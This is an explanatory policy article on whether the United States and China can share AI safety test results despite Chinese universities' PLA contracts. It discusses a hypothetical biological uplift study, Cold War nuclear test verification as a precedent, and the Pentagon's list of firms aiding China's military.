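Tsinghua University employs several supporters of cooperation on AI safety. It also won seven of the PLA contracts in the CSET study, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones and another for a system that models how groups of AI agents behave. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 of the contracts. After a House committee criticised such military ties in 2024, the University of California, Berkeley ended its partnership with Tsinghua.

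If a Tsinghua researcher whose department has one of these contracts ran a public cyber test on an open-weight model and compared scores with the American centre, the PLA would learn almost nothing, since it can download both itself. The PLA might learn a good deal if the Americans sent an unpublished attack instead, but excluding Tsinghua would not prevent that, because a researcher with no defence funding could also be asked to hand over the file under the intelligence law.

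Critics argue more convincingly that testing skill is itself useful to an army. Beijing Jiaotong University won a PLA contract for both a module that analyses uncertainty in an AI system and an environment for verifying it. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA specialists complain that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes proposes over-aggressive targets and that tests of such models use samples too small to trust. Good advice on how many attempts a test needs would help them fix the sampling problem.

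People disagree about whether Americans should mind if their testing advice helps the Chinese military. Better testing could make Chinese weapons more effective, but it could also prevent a faulty weapon from starting a conflict. General advice on sample sizes is already in statistics textbooks, but an American tester could reasonably refuse to help anyone with a particular military system.

A rule against partners with defence funding would also exclude many Americans. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, and the American testing centre develops tests with the Defense Department. The two sides could instead ask each named participant to disclose military work, and bar anyone with a related contract from the project. These disclosures would be hard to check in China, so they should not be the only protection for a secret test. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance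 Military AI* quotes Sam Bresnick, a co-author of the study, on why Washington may prefer a general ban: "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy."

### A biological test that interests soldiers

Suppose that a civilian laboratory in Shanghai gives 40 students a harmless task that resembles a step in making a dangerous pathogen. Twenty are allowed to use an AI model, and 12 of them succeed. The other 20 are allowed to use only the internet, and five succeed. The model has raised the success rate from 25 to 60 per cent. Health officials would want this result so that the developer could strengthen the safeguards, and the military would want it because someone might attack its soldiers with a pathogen.

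The two countries could better decide which results to share by asking who could do something new with the information than by asking whether it interests the military. Any danger serious enough to test for will interest soldiers, so withholding everything of military interest would leave nothing worth sharing. The comparison of 60 per cent with 25 would be little help to an army, which can employ trained biologists. A list of the steps on which the model helped most would be more useful to a small group of amateurs. If the test measures whether a model can help experts design something new, however, a state weapons programme could use the results.

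Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subjects for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants such abilities to spread to third parties. Cyberattacks are a harder subject because both countries carry them out. The United States and China have also both joined the convention that bans biological weapons, while no treaty bans hacking. However, the United States has questioned in its compliance reports whether China fully ended its old biological weapons programme, a charge Beijing rejects. An American official who believed those reports would want to share little beyond a test's headline result.

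### Safety work between military rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear risks while their nuclear scientists were still doing military work. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. In August 1988 Soviet specialists measured the force of an American nuclear test in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured one at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Many of those present worked on nuclear weapons. They were comparing instruments so that each side could trust the measurements needed to check a treaty limit on the size of tests.

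This is close to what AI testers would do if they ran the same public test on the same model. It suggests that working for the military need not disqualify a partner, and in 1988 it was an advantage, because weapons scientists knew what to measure and had their governments' permission to be there. Werbach adds that the Cold War rivals cooperated because both thought an accidental nuclear launch would be a disaster. Leaders who feared losing control of an AI system might reason the same way.

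The comparison has limits. A visitor who measures an explosion does not learn how to build a bomb, but someone who reads the log of an AI model's successful attack may learn how to carry it out. The two governments also owned their weapons and employed the scientists, while private companies own most frontier models. The measurements took place 14 years after the leaders signed the treaty, which is far too slow for AI.

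### What could change

The Pentagon can change individual listings quickly. In February 2026 it named Alibaba and Baidu, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026), then withdrew the list within minutes and published the final version only after Trump had visited Beijing. A defence secretary who wanted to help a testing exchange could remove a company from the list, as the courts have already forced the Pentagon to do once.

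The suspicion behind the list is much more durable. Congress requires the Pentagon to publish the list every year, and the Biden and Trump administrations have both added leading Chinese technology companies to it. Neither country is likely to stop its armed forces from using its best AI, whoever is in power. The Communist Party could remove military-civil fusion from its charter at its next congress, but after two Five-Year Plans that omitted the phrase, few people in Washington would believe that the policy had ended.
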